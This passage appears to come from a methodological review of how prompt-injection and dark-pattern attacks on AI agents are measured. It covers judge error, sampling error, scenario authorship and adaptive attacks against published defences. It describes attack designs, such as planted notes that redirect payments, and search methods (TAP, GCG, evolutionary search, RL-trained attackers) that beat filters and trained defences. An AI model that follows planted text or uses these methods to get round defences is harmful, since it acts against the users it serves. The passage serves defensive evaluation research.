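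All 48 runs came from one agent, based on GPT-4.1, whereas the benchmark used the judge on nine models. The researchers also compared six versions of the judge, apparently on the same 48 runs, and kept the best one, so its agreement on new runs would probably be a little lower.

The published precision and recall show that the judge flagged the undesired intention in all 30 runs where people found it, and in 3 of the 18 where they did not. Its false positive rate was therefore 17%, although it was wrong in only 6% of all runs. Because the false positive rate is based on just 18 runs, its 95% interval is about 4% to 41%.

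All three mistakes came from tasks with contradictory or impossible goals. In one, the user asks for an image to be cropped to negative dimensions. Some agents opened the image before recognising the problem and stopping. People usually accepted this, but the judge counted it as noticing too late. When assessing completion, the judge sometimes credited an agent with sending an email when its final click had failed.

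Shayegani and colleagues also ran the judge three times on the same runs of three agents and got identical intention rates each time. This rules out much random variation in the judge, but it could still be making the same mistakes every time.

### How judge errors shift a rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it flags by mistake. Real successes contribute TPR × true rate to the measured rate. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − true rate of the runs and contribute FPR times that share. Adding the two gives

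expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right in 80% of cases on each. The table gives the errors their figures imply for 100 runs.

| System | Real successes flagged | Real failures flagged | Correct verdicts | Measured rate |
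|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 80 | 46% |
| B | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 80 | 60% |

The judge misses more successes on A and raises more false alarms on B, so B looks 14 points worse. Reporting only the 80% accuracy would hide this. If the TPR and FPR were the same for both systems, the judge would on average keep them in the right order, but the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 12.

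In practice, judges treat some models differently from others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite jailbreak tests by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. The two judges ranked the models in opposite orders, so at least one ranking was wrong.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and attacks truly succeed 1% of the time. The expected measured rate is 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%, and roughly five out of six flagged runs are false alarms. This judge overstates every true rate below one third and understates every rate above it. At low rates, having people read all the flagged runs can remove the false alarms with little effort, although it doesn't recover the successes that the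 judge missed.

Researchers who know the judge's error rates can also solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, with an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. In BLIND-ACT, for example, Claude Opus 4 had a measured intention rate of 21.1% when prompted to pause and reflect before each step. Using the TPR of 100% and FPR of 17% from the 48 labelled runs, the corrected rate is about 5%. An FPR of 4% would make it about 18%, and any FPR above 21% would make it negative, which in practice means zero. Hand-labelling more runs would reduce the uncertainty about the FPR, but scoring more runs with the same judge would not. When the true rate is low, most of the additional labelled runs should be ones without the undesired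 behaviour, because those determine the FPR.

The correction for Opus 4 also uses error rates measured on GPT-4.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a correction across models requires the judge to make errors at the same rate on each, a condition that fails in the example with systems A and B. The correction is also unstable for weak judges, whose TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by the difference between the two.

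### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, a rate from a limited sample is uncertain. For *n* independent runs and a measured rate *p*, the usual approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If an agent has an MR of 42% on 122 independent tasks, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 122), or about 9 percentage points, which gives an interval of 33% to 51%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

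The formula fails for a rate of zero, where it gives a margin of zero. An exact method instead finds the highest true rate that would still leave a 2.5% chance of seeing no successes. For the study with no successes in 140 attacks, solving (1 − *p*)¹⁴⁰ = 0.025 gives *p* = 2.6%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6% if the runs were independent. Many of the zeros in the hand-reviewed experiment by Illendula and colleagues come from 50 runs each, which allows a true rate of up to 7.1%.

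### Runs that share a task, app, wording or attacker

These intervals are calculated as if every run were independent. Runs that have something in common tend to turn out alike, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 unrelated runs. AgentHazard's 122 live tasks come from only 12 apps, and in the 2025 version Liu and colleagues designed a set of scenarios for each task. If file names easily mislead an agent, all the tasks in a file-based app raise its MR together. Attackers create the same problem when they reuse one text many times, as in the Gray Swan competition.

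A common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* measures how alike the runs within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With about 10 tasks per app and a *ρ* of 0.1, the variance nearly doubles, and the margin of error around 42% grows from 9 to 12 percentage points.

Correlation between runs widens the margin of error more when many runs repeat a few ideas. In the chatbot experiment, Illendula and colleagues tested each model 1,000 times in each condition, using 25 attack ideas with four wordings each and ten repeats per wording. The highest rate for GLM-5.3-Flash was 13.4%. The standard formula, which treats runs as independent, gives a margin of 2.1 percentage points. If runs of the same idea had a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.2, the margin would be about 6 points.

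In the paper's hand-reviewed experiment, planted text written as an ordinary instruction never succeeded in 400 runs. Those runs used only two such texts, one for each malicious objective, with and without markers that imitate a reasoning block. The result is good evidence about those two texts on the two models tested, but weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that this style of attack never succeeds, because a third text might have worked.

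The standard remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups. A program draws scenarios at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original. It then calculates the rate from all the runs of each scenario it drew. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, combines this method with the judge correction. Each round resamples the papers and redraws the judge's error rates, so the interval reflects both kinds of uncertainty.

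Resampling fails when every run has the same outcome, because every resample then gives the same rate. In that case, *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), a study of phone agents, uses an interval whose sample size is the number of tasks instead of the number of runs. If a result of zero in 140 runs came from 14 scenarios tried ten times each, and repeats of a scenario always agreed, using the number of scenarios as the sample size would raise the upper limit from 2.6% to 23%.

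Whether to resample scenarios or apps depends on the claim. Resampling scenarios is enough for a claim about the 12 apps in AgentHazard. A claim about phone apps in general requires resampling apps, and 12 are too few for a reliable confidence interval.

### Repeating runs

Repeating a scenario shows how much an agent's behaviour varies, but doesn't replace testing new scenarios. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. The other tasks on which it succeeded at least once, about 42% of the total, had mixed results, so a single run could have shown either success or failure. These were ordinary tasks, but there is little reason to expect an agent to respond more consistently to planted text.

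Switching off random sampling in the model, usually by setting its "temperature" to zero, doesn't remove the variation between runs. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this with a small Qwen model, it succeeded in 29.3% of runs but completed only 16.6% of tasks in all three attempts. The two figures would have been equal if the system were fully deterministic. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, 113 of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in an equivalent one, both at temperature zero.

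The next table shows the benefits and limits of repeating runs. Suppose half of a large pool of scenarios mislead an agent 80% of the time and the other half mislead it 4% of the time, so the true MR is 42%.

| Design | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 122 scenarios, one run each | 122 | ±8.8 points |
| 122 scenarios, ten runs each | 1,220 | ±7.0 points |
| 1,220 scenarios, one run each | 1,220 | ±2.8 points |

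Ten times as many runs of the same scenarios barely narrow the margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of scenarios. Ignoring the grouping of runs by scenario would give a margin of ±2.8 points for the second design. But if the question concerned only those 122 scenarios, the repeats would reduce the margin to about 1.8 points.

Reporting results for each scenario lets readers calculate whichever interval they need and see variation that totals hide. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that two runs of the same web agent can have almost equal success rates but different outcomes on many individual tasks.

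In studies that train a model, results can also vary from one training run to the next. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, fine-tuned a computer-use agent to correct particular mistakes. In an earlier draft, they reported 0 successes in 14 when they tried to teach it to click a certain filter button, and concluded that training could not fix the problem. If those 14 results were independent, the true rate was probably below 23%. When they repeated the training five times, the resulting agents clicked the button on 0% to 86% of new test screens, averaging 53%.

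Retesting a finished model on the same saved screens gave the same result each time. The variation came from the data drawn for training and from unexplained differences between training runs. The finding of almost no evaluation noise applies to single actions on saved screens, so it doesn't conflict with the unstable live runs on OSWorld. In research on attacks, 1,000 tests of one fine-tuned defence or one trained attacker still cover only one training run.

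Results from live tests can also vary for mundane reasons. In the same study, one set-up succeeded in all five runs, and then an identical one failed in all five. Sahu and Pandey traced the difference to a server that reloaded the model before every run.

### Faulty tasks

Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks. One reviewer examined every task and a second checked a random sample. In one task, the answer key gives a price of 24.93 where Epoch AI calculates 25.27, and another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers could not identify. OSWorld's maintainers also updated most of the instructions in July 2025 and about another 10% since, so scores from different dates may come from different versions of the test.

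Tasks can be valid but unclear. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state the success criteria, GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. Some of the original failures therefore occurred because the agent guessed the checker's criteria incorrectly.

Different faults in an attack test affect the results differently. An impossible user task lowers clean success but may leave the MR unchanged, while planted text that fails to appear lowers the MR. If the text fails to appear in 12 of 122 scenarios and the agent is misled in 42% of the rest, the reported MR is about 38%.

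It is best to find such faults before testing. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) presents a benchmark of phone agents facing pop-ups and other disruptions. Experts checked that each task was solvable, that it stayed solvable with the disruption, and that the disruption could plausibly occur. In the sample they validated, 91% of tasks met all three criteria, and the researchers revised the rest before including them.

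### Excluding tasks after seeing the results

Researchers often discover a fault in a task only after a strange result prompts them to check it. They can legitimately remove the task if the fault would justify removal regardless of what the agent did, and if they check every other task for the same fault.

Suppose an agent is misled in 30 of 100 scenarios, and 10 scenarios are faulty, 3 among the misled runs and 7 among the others. Removing all ten leaves 27 of 90, still 30%. A developer who inspects only the misled runs will remove 3 and report 27 of 97, or 27.8%. Someone who wants to show that the attacks work, and inspects only the failed ones, will remove 7 and report 30 of 93, or 32.3%. Every exclusion is justified, but the rate moves in the direction the inspector wanted. A reviewer who doesn't know the outcomes can avoid this, and publishing the rate with and without the excluded scenarios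 shows how much the exclusions change it.

Runs that crash also need careful handling. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* reruns tasks after an emulator crash or a failed connection to the model, logs each event and reports how often it happened. Rerunning is sensible when the agent did not cause the crash, but in BLIND-ACT some agents kept trying to create an impossibly large disk partition until the virtual machine could no longer start. Discarding every run with a broken machine would have removed some of the most harmful behaviour in the benchmark.

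Adding runs after seeing results can also bias a study. Sahu and Pandey began with five runs per agent on each of three live tasks. One task showed a promising difference, so they added more runs there, ending with 8 successes in 20 runs for the trained agent and 0 in 15 for the original. They report a p-value of 0.006, but the standard calculation assumes that the number of runs did not depend on early results. They left the other two tasks at five runs per agent, arguing that more runs would not change the conclusion. On one of those tasks, both agents failed all five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 52% for each.

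## Scenarios fixed in advance: written by people, by template or by a language model

The choice of scenarios often adds more uncertainty to a rate than the number of runs does, so it matters who or what makes that choice. Few sets of scenarios are purely human-crafted or purely automated, though researchers tend to describe them as one or the other. Each of a scenario's four parts (task, place, wording and target action) can come from a different source.

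### Who wrote which part

*SusBench* (2025) tests whether computer-use agents fall for manipulative web design. A language model generated its tasks from seed tasks that people had written or taken from an older benchmark, and at least one of the researchers then checked and revised each generated task.

Two other projects divide the work differently. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) converts existing agent benchmarks into injection tests. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) is a benchmark of manipulative design that pairs generated websites with archived copies of real ones. The table shows who supplied each part in these two projects and in AgentHazard.

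| Scenarios | User's task | Place | Wording | Action sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard, live tests of 2025 | People | People | A program or human experts | People |
| AgentHazard, static set | People | People | Language model | People |
| METAPI | Earlier benchmarks | Language model | Language model | Language model |
| DECEPTICON, generated sites | Language model | Language model | Language model | Language model |
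| DECEPTICON, real sites | Researchers and agents | Site designers | Site designers | Site designers |

Authors also differ in how much information they have about the target. The designers of the real websites in DECEPTICON wrote for human customers and probably had no agent in mind. The language model that wrote AgentHazard's static set was given a screenshot, the user's exact task and the action the scenario had to cause. METAPI's model is given a full record of how an agent carried out the task. Authors with more information, whether people or programs, should mislead agents more often.

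Screening scenarios also affects the rate. Suppose 40 of 100 scenarios mislead an agent, and the researchers discard 30 that misled no agent in a pilot. If the agent behaves the same way again, the rate rises from 40% to 57%. It is legitimate to remove broken scenarios, but the rate estimates something different if weak ones are removed as well. Wang and colleagues discard attacks that are infeasible, harmless or impossible to score. They keep attacks that never worked during development, which make up about a quarter of the final set. Cuvin and colleagues had people remove almost 70% of the generated tasks because they were faulty, unsolvable or redundant, so they had to generate about 2,000 tasks to get 600 usable ones. But before this review, an agent had tried each task, and the generator had used the results to make the manipulation more effective. The researchers limited this to one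 round to avoid fitting the tasks to that agent.

### AgentHazard's three levels of wording

In the 2025 version of AgentHazard, Liu and colleagues directly compared planted text written by a program with planted text written by human experts. The program wrote the first two of three levels, a bare instruction and a template that added the aim of the user's task. The experts wrote the third. The table gives the average misleading rate (MR) for each level.

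| Author and text | Click | Navigate | Terminate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, bare instruction | 7.6% | 3.5% | 18.4% | 9.8% |
| Program, template with the task's aim | 27.2% | 16.4% | 30.6% | 24.8% |
| Human experts | 34.9% | 8.5% | 43.1% | 28.8% |

Adding the task's aim raised the average by 15 points, while replacing the template with expert writing raised it by only 4. The first comparison is cleaner, because a program wrote both texts and they differ mainly in the aim. In this experiment, then, knowing what the user wanted helped the attacks more than expertise did. In the pop-up study described earlier, attacks also became much weaker when they no longer quoted the user's request. A real attacker who has to guess the task would probably do better than the bare instruction and worse than the template.

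The 4-point gap is an average of results that go in opposite directions. The experts scored 7.7 points higher than the template on clicks and 12.5 higher on termination, but 7.9 lower on navigation. Without navigation, which the 2026 version no longer tests, the averages are 28.9% for the template and 39.0% for the experts, a gap of 10 points.

The experts' poor result on navigation may come from the scoring, since the navigation rule doesn't count agents that respond by clicking. A more persuasive text could therefore have misled more agents and still scored lower. The gain on termination is less doubtful. Some agents quit early whatever they read, but this should raise the rate about equally for both authors and so affect the difference little.

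Even a gap of 10 points is weak evidence about expertise in general. These experts had to write text that could pass for ordinary app content, and may have made it less forceful to keep it plausible. They were also given the task and the action to cause, but much of an attacker's skill may lie in choosing those, or in revising a text after seeing how an agent responds. The template also reflects some expertise, because whoever designed it had already worked out that mentioning the user's aim would help.

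Expert text can differ from a template in length, tone, pretext and fit with the app, and any of these differences could explain the gap. The template also repeats one pattern across all the tasks. If that pattern was weak, the whole level would score low, and another template might have matched the experts.

### Model-written text on screens that people chose

For AgentHazard's static set, people chose the screens and wrote the tasks, and a language model wrote the planted text. Following its prompt, the model drafted the text, then revised it in a single pass to tie it to the user's task, give it a pretext and cut unnecessary words. The model received no feedback on how any agent reacted.

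The prompt prescribed the type of pretext. For clicks, the text should present the action as a necessary step in the task. For termination, it should imitate a notice that the task is finished or impossible. The set contains more than 3,000 scenarios but only two basic strategies, so the screens and tasks vary much more than the ways of misleading an agent.

Liu and colleagues conclude that model-written text misleads agents nearly as often as the manually written text in their live tests. The overall averages are fairly close (36.1% static, 42.0% live), but the static average includes GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which had low rates (17.5% and 13.7%) and were not in the live tests. The next table compares only the models tested in both, with static rates averaged over input types and live rates averaged over agents.

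| Backbone model | Static, model-written text | Live, manually written text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.8% | 36.9% |

The language model now looks like the better author against the two OpenAI models and the worse one against DeepSeek-R1. None of these gaps can be attributed to the author, because the apps, tasks and number of steps also differ. The mix of target actions also affects the rate. In the static tests, GPT-4o had an MR of 37.3% for clicks and 67.8% for termination. With the same author, a set with three clicks for every termination would give it an MR of about 45%, and a set with three terminations for every click would give about 60%.

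Running both kinds of text in the same 122 live tasks would answer the question better. It would also be easy, since AgentHazard stores the planted text in a configuration file.

### Building injection tests from ordinary benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built METAPI because capability benchmarks grow and change faster than injection benchmarks, which usually need their own simulated environments. They applied it to AppWorld, where an agent uses nine consumer apps; VitaBench, where it handles customers' requests for deliveries, shop services or travel; and Terminal-Bench, where it works on a command line. These agents call tools or type commands instead of operating a graphical interface, so the rates measured on these benchmarks don't transfer directly to computer-use agents.

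METAPI first runs an agent on the original task and records what it does. A language model then identifies the actions the task requires, the information those actions depend on and who owns each piece. In one example, the user wants to collect money from friends who haven't paid for a dinner. The agent reads the payment history, which contains a note from Stephen, who has already paid. An attack in that note could raise the amount requested from another friend, Jamie, from $31 to $300. This is an "action-deflection" attack, because it changes something the agent would do anyway. An "action-injection" attack would add a new action, such as sending Stephen the user's password.

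An owner-authority rule determines which goals count as attacks. If the task doesn't depend on text a person wrote, any malicious goal counts. If it does, a goal counts only if it goes beyond what that person may decide. A job candidate may claim expertise in a CV but may not tell the recruiter's agent to hire them. A company may change the amount on its own bill, but the sender of an unrelated email may not. The rule offers one answer to the earlier dispute over whether fake reviews belong in injection tests, because it separates false or flattering information from attempts to take over a decision. However, a language model applies the rule, and cases it can't decide are kept.

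METAPI took 50 tasks from each benchmark and produced 183 attacks on 107 tasks. A language model tuned each attack's wording against the target agent over up to 12 rounds, so only the other three parts were fixed in advance.

The place of an attack comes from one recorded run, and in a later run the agent may never go there. Wang and colleagues therefore report two rates. With *N* attacks, *S* successes and *U* attacks that the agent is known to have missed,

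net rate = *S* / *N*

effective rate = *S* / (*N* − *U*)

These correspond roughly to completion over all runs and completion given an encounter. Success requires only that the agent request the harmful tool call with the right details, even if the call then fails.

| Benchmark and defence | *S* | *N* | *N* − *U* | Net rate | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, none | 24 | 48 | 41 | 50.0% | 58.5% |
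| VitaBench, none | 39 | 85 | 83 | 45.9% | 47.0% |
| Terminal-Bench, none | 20 | 45 | 38 | 44.4% | 52.6% |
| AppWorld, Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 48 | 4 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| VitaBench, Meta-SecAlign | 10 | 85 | 28 | 11.8% | 35.7% |
| Terminal-Bench, CaMeL | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0.0% | undefined |

The two rates are fairly close for the undefended agent, whose own runs determined where the attacks were placed. They are far apart for Meta-SecAlign, a small model trained to resist injection. It reached only 4 of the 48 attack locations in AppWorld, where it scored 22.9% on ordinary tasks, against 82.5% for the undefended agent. One of those four attacks succeeded, which is too little evidence to call the model safe or unsafe. CaMeL, which plans the whole task as a program before reading any outside content, reached none of the attacks in Terminal-Bench and completed none of the ordinary tasks, so its rate of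 zero does not show that it resists attacks. Any scenario written around one agent's path will have this problem when it is used to test another agent.

No defence combined strong security with high performance on ordinary tasks. Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data, cut the net rate on VitaBench from 45.9% to 20.0% with little loss of performance, but on Terminal-Bench it only reduced the rate from 44.4% to 37.8%. All these figures come from single runs.

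### Generated websites and real ones

DECEPTICON's manipulative designs, often called dark patterns, include preselected add-ons, false urgency and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The attacker is the site's owner, who controls the page and so has far more power than the attacker in AgentHazard. Some of these designs might not count as attacks under METAPI's authority rule, since a shop is allowed to decide what its own checkout offers.

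Language models built the 600 generated tasks, using designs that earlier studies had documented on real sites. For the other 100, agents browsed real websites, a model flagged possible dark patterns, and people confirmed them before archiving the pages. This second set therefore contains real designs, but only those a model flagged. The table shows how often each design had its intended effect, whether or not the agent also completed the user's task.

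| Agent | Generated sites | Real sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Magnitude scaffold | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| OpenAI o3, Browser-Use scaffold | 59.6% | 55.0% |
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% |

The six agents' rates average 71.1% on generated sites and 66.4% on real ones. Cuvin and colleagues summarise the rates as above 70% on both sets, but only GPT-4o exceeded 70% on real sites. The human figures come from 200 participants, who were not told about the dark patterns.

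Much of the gap between the two sets comes from their different mixes of categories. Unwanted additions to an order make up 45% of the real tasks but only 15% of the generated ones. Obstruction and false popularity, which worked best on agents, are more common in the generated set. If the generated set had the same mix as the real one, the agents' average on generated sites would fall to about 67.9%, 1.5 points above their average on real sites. The same adjustment raises people's rate on generated sites from 31.0% to about 40%, above their 33.4% on real sites. Within categories, the generated designs therefore seem to mislead people somewhat more often than the real ones do, but agents about equally often. These estimates are rough because three of the six real categories contain only four to six tasks.

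The generated sites also have a clean version without the dark pattern. On the clean version, the agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never produced the unwanted outcome, so the dark pattern clearly caused that outcome where it did occur. The real sites have no such control, so an agent that buys a promoted product there might have bought it anyway.

### What each source does well

Generating scenarios makes it easier to cover unusual attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) classify injections by nine binary properties, such as whether the text is hidden from the user and whether the attack waits for a condition. They examined nine benchmarks and found that most concentrate on visible, unconditional attacks in a single piece of text. Together, the benchmarks lack about 19 of the 144 possible pairs of categories (13%).

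Chang and colleagues also generated variants of 40 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark of tool-calling agents. The original attacks succeeded in 5% of cases against Llama 3.3 70B and in none against GPT-4o mini, while the variants succeeded in 25% and 45%, respectively. They warn that tasks, goals and success criteria may differ between the two sets, so the increase does not isolate the effect of generating variants. It does show that the original 40 cases understated how vulnerable the two models are.

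People can also write a large set of attacks with narrow coverage. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public competition, contains 208,095 different attack texts but only four attack scenarios. Generated sets can be just as narrow if every text comes from the same prompt or if the environment allows few harmful actions. In METAPI's VitaBench set, 53 of 87 attacks aim to create or change a delivery order.

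Generated text can also be less realistic. AgentHazard's planted texts never exceed 30 tokens, whereas the median text in METAPI's VitaBench attacks is 480 characters long. METAPI puts these texts in product and store names, and many real shops would not accept names that long. Content that people wrote for a real site shows that such content can exist there, but people who write attacks for a benchmark may produce text that is just as artificial.

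METAPI's attacks cost $0.32 to $0.39 each in model fees, about $65 in total, far less than experts would charge. These figures exclude the work of connecting each benchmark and screening the Terminal-Bench tasks by hand. People had to check more than three generated tasks for each one that DECEPTICON kept. Generating attacks with a model therefore moves much of the human work from writing to checking.

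A published set of texts is equally reproducible whether people, a template or a language model wrote it. If the set is unpublished, the same template will recreate it, but a language model may write different texts from the same prompt, and its provider may withdraw the model. Texts by human experts are no easier to recreate. Studies should therefore publish enough to rerun the exact scenarios, with restricted access if the texts still mislead current agents.

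### A fair comparison of authors

To isolate the effect of who writes the text, researchers would keep the user's task, the screen, the text's location and the target action fixed, and vary only the wording. A template, a language model, an untrained person and an expert would each produce one text per scenario. All four would get the same brief, including a screenshot, information about the user's task and a length limit, and none would see an agent's response. Researchers would then test each text on the same agents for the same number of runs.

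A comparison of people, templates and language models should include several of each, because one gifted expert or one poor prompt could decide the result. Language models need particular care. When Wang and colleagues varied the model that wrote METAPI's attacks on AppWorld, the success rate was 29% with GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 50% with DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5. They attribute the low figure to GPT's refusals to write injections. A fair test should report the rate with refusals counted as failures, to measure what a model will do for an attacker, and with refusals excluded, to measure how well it writes injections.

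People who don't know who wrote each text should do any screening before the tests. The test also needs the clean runs and neutral-text runs described earlier.

Because every author covers the same scenarios, the comparison can use the difference within each one. With one run per text, let *D* be the difference between two authors' misleading rates, *d* the share of scenarios in which exactly one of their texts misleads the agent, and *n* the number of scenarios. The approximate 95% margin for *D* is

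1.96 × √((*d* − *D*²) / *n*)

Suppose the true gap is 4 points, as in AgentHazard's overall averages, and the two texts lead to different outcomes in 20% of scenarios. With 58 scenarios, the number of tasks in AgentHazard's 2025 version, the margin of error for one agent would be about 11 points. With 122 it would be 8, and with 1,000 just under 3. Averaging over several agents would reduce the margin only somewhat, because they would all face the same texts. A small test could therefore detect a large advantage for experts but not rule out a modest one.

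A second experiment could let each author choose the place and the target action as well, within the same threat model and time limit. It would show who designs better attacks overall, but not which choice made the difference. Varying the brief would also be worthwhile. If half the authors knew the user's exact task and the other half only the app, the results would show whether expertise can make up for not knowing what the user wants.

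## Attacks adapted to the target: human competitors and automated search

In the comparison proposed above, no author sees how an agent responds. An attacker who can test a text, watch it fail and write a better one has a large advantage. Researchers call attacks revised in this way adaptive. Their success rates depend on who revises them, what the attacker can observe and how many tries they get.

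### How feedback changes an attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps: propose texts, score how well they work, select the most promising, and update the process that proposes new ones.

In a contest that Nasr and colleagues organised, human competitors wrote an attack text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revised the text and tried again. A person can often tell from one failed run whether the agent missed the text or treated it as suspicious, which need different revisions.

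A language model can write and revise the attacks instead of a person. In TAP, the tree search mentioned earlier, an attacker model writes several candidates and a second model scores the target's response to each. The program drops the low-scoring candidates, and the attacker model writes variations on the rest. In the evolutionary search used by Nasr and colleagues, a model also revises earlier attempts, but the program stores these in a database and gives the model a varied sample of them, with their scores, for writing the next batch.

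GCG, a token-level search, refines a string of characters by replacing individual tokens. It uses the target's weights to estimate which replacements would make a chosen reply more likely, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. The added text is usually gibberish, and the method needs access to weights, which aren't available for closed models.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The attacker writes a group of texts, and training makes it more likely to produce texts like those that scored above the group's average. If *R*ᵢ is the score of text *i*, a common method called GRPO calculates the text's advantage as

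*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the attacker writes four texts and all of them fail. If only success counts, every score is zero, so no text has an advantage and the attacker learns nothing. If another model instead judges how close each text came and gives scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.4. The second and third texts then have positive advantages, and training can make progress before any attack has worked. Search methods also need more than a record of success or failure. Nasr and colleagues note that scoring only success or failure would turn their method into random search, so they also gave it the target's output and a score from 1 to 10.

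### People and search against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For prompt injection against agents, they used 80 cases from AgentDojo and allowed an evolutionary search up to 800 queries per case. The table compares this search with one of AgentDojo's fixed templates.

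| Defence | Backbone model | Fixed template | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Training against injection | Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard, a filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON, a second run that checks tool calls | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |

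The full results cover 32 combinations of model and defence, and the fixed template scored zero on 12 of them. On those 12, the search succeeded in 47% to 89% of cases. A zero score with the template was therefore very weak evidence of how an agent would do against a more persistent attacker.

Some of the increase comes from making more attempts rather than from learning. The template had one text, while the search could try hundreds. The search wrote eight candidates per round, so if each candidate used one query, half of its successes against undefended Gemini came in the first two rounds, when it had received little or no feedback. Several drafts written for the specific task were often enough. Successes against GPT-5 Mini typically took about eight rounds, so feedback probably mattered more there.

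The human contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and shared 29 scenarios with the automated tests. In each of these scenarios at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 of the 29 (69%). This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search, and Nasr and colleagues expect the search to do much better with several independent runs. Among the people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and two others did worse than the search.

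Competitors' skill varied widely, so an average over all their attempts mixes experts with beginners and people who resubmitted texts in bulk. A person may spend ten minutes on one text while a program submits hundreds, so counting attempts makes the program look inefficient even if it finishes sooner. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The contest's scoring was also stricter, because it required the agent to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's.

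The contest's rates show how unreliable averages over attempts can be. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with a filter called PromptGuard. With Spotlighting, the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. These defences are unlikely to have helped the attackers that much. More likely, different people attempted the defended and undefended versions, or attackers submitted better texts to the defended one.

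### The Agent Red Teaming competition

A much larger contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 across 44 scenarios with simulated tools. They didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and human experts handled appeals.

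The counts imply that about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, yet the published average is 12.7%. The figures probably differ because *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* divides successes by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. The average also combines direct and indirect attacks. Direct attacks, in which the competitor played the user, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1%. The gap was wider for goals that required the agent to take a forbidden action, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and indirect ones in 36.8%.

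Competitors reused successful texts, as in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. One pattern, in which only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into the ART benchmark, the source of the Claude Opus 4.5 figures given earlier. Most of the 19 models they tested failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Including only attacks that had already succeeded raises these rates, as in the replay experiment described earlier. The attacks are also fixed, even though they came from an adaptive contest, so a model released in 2026 faces texts that people tuned against models from early 2025 and that nobody revises when they fail. Competitors in the later Arena, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, could adapt their texts to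 newer models.

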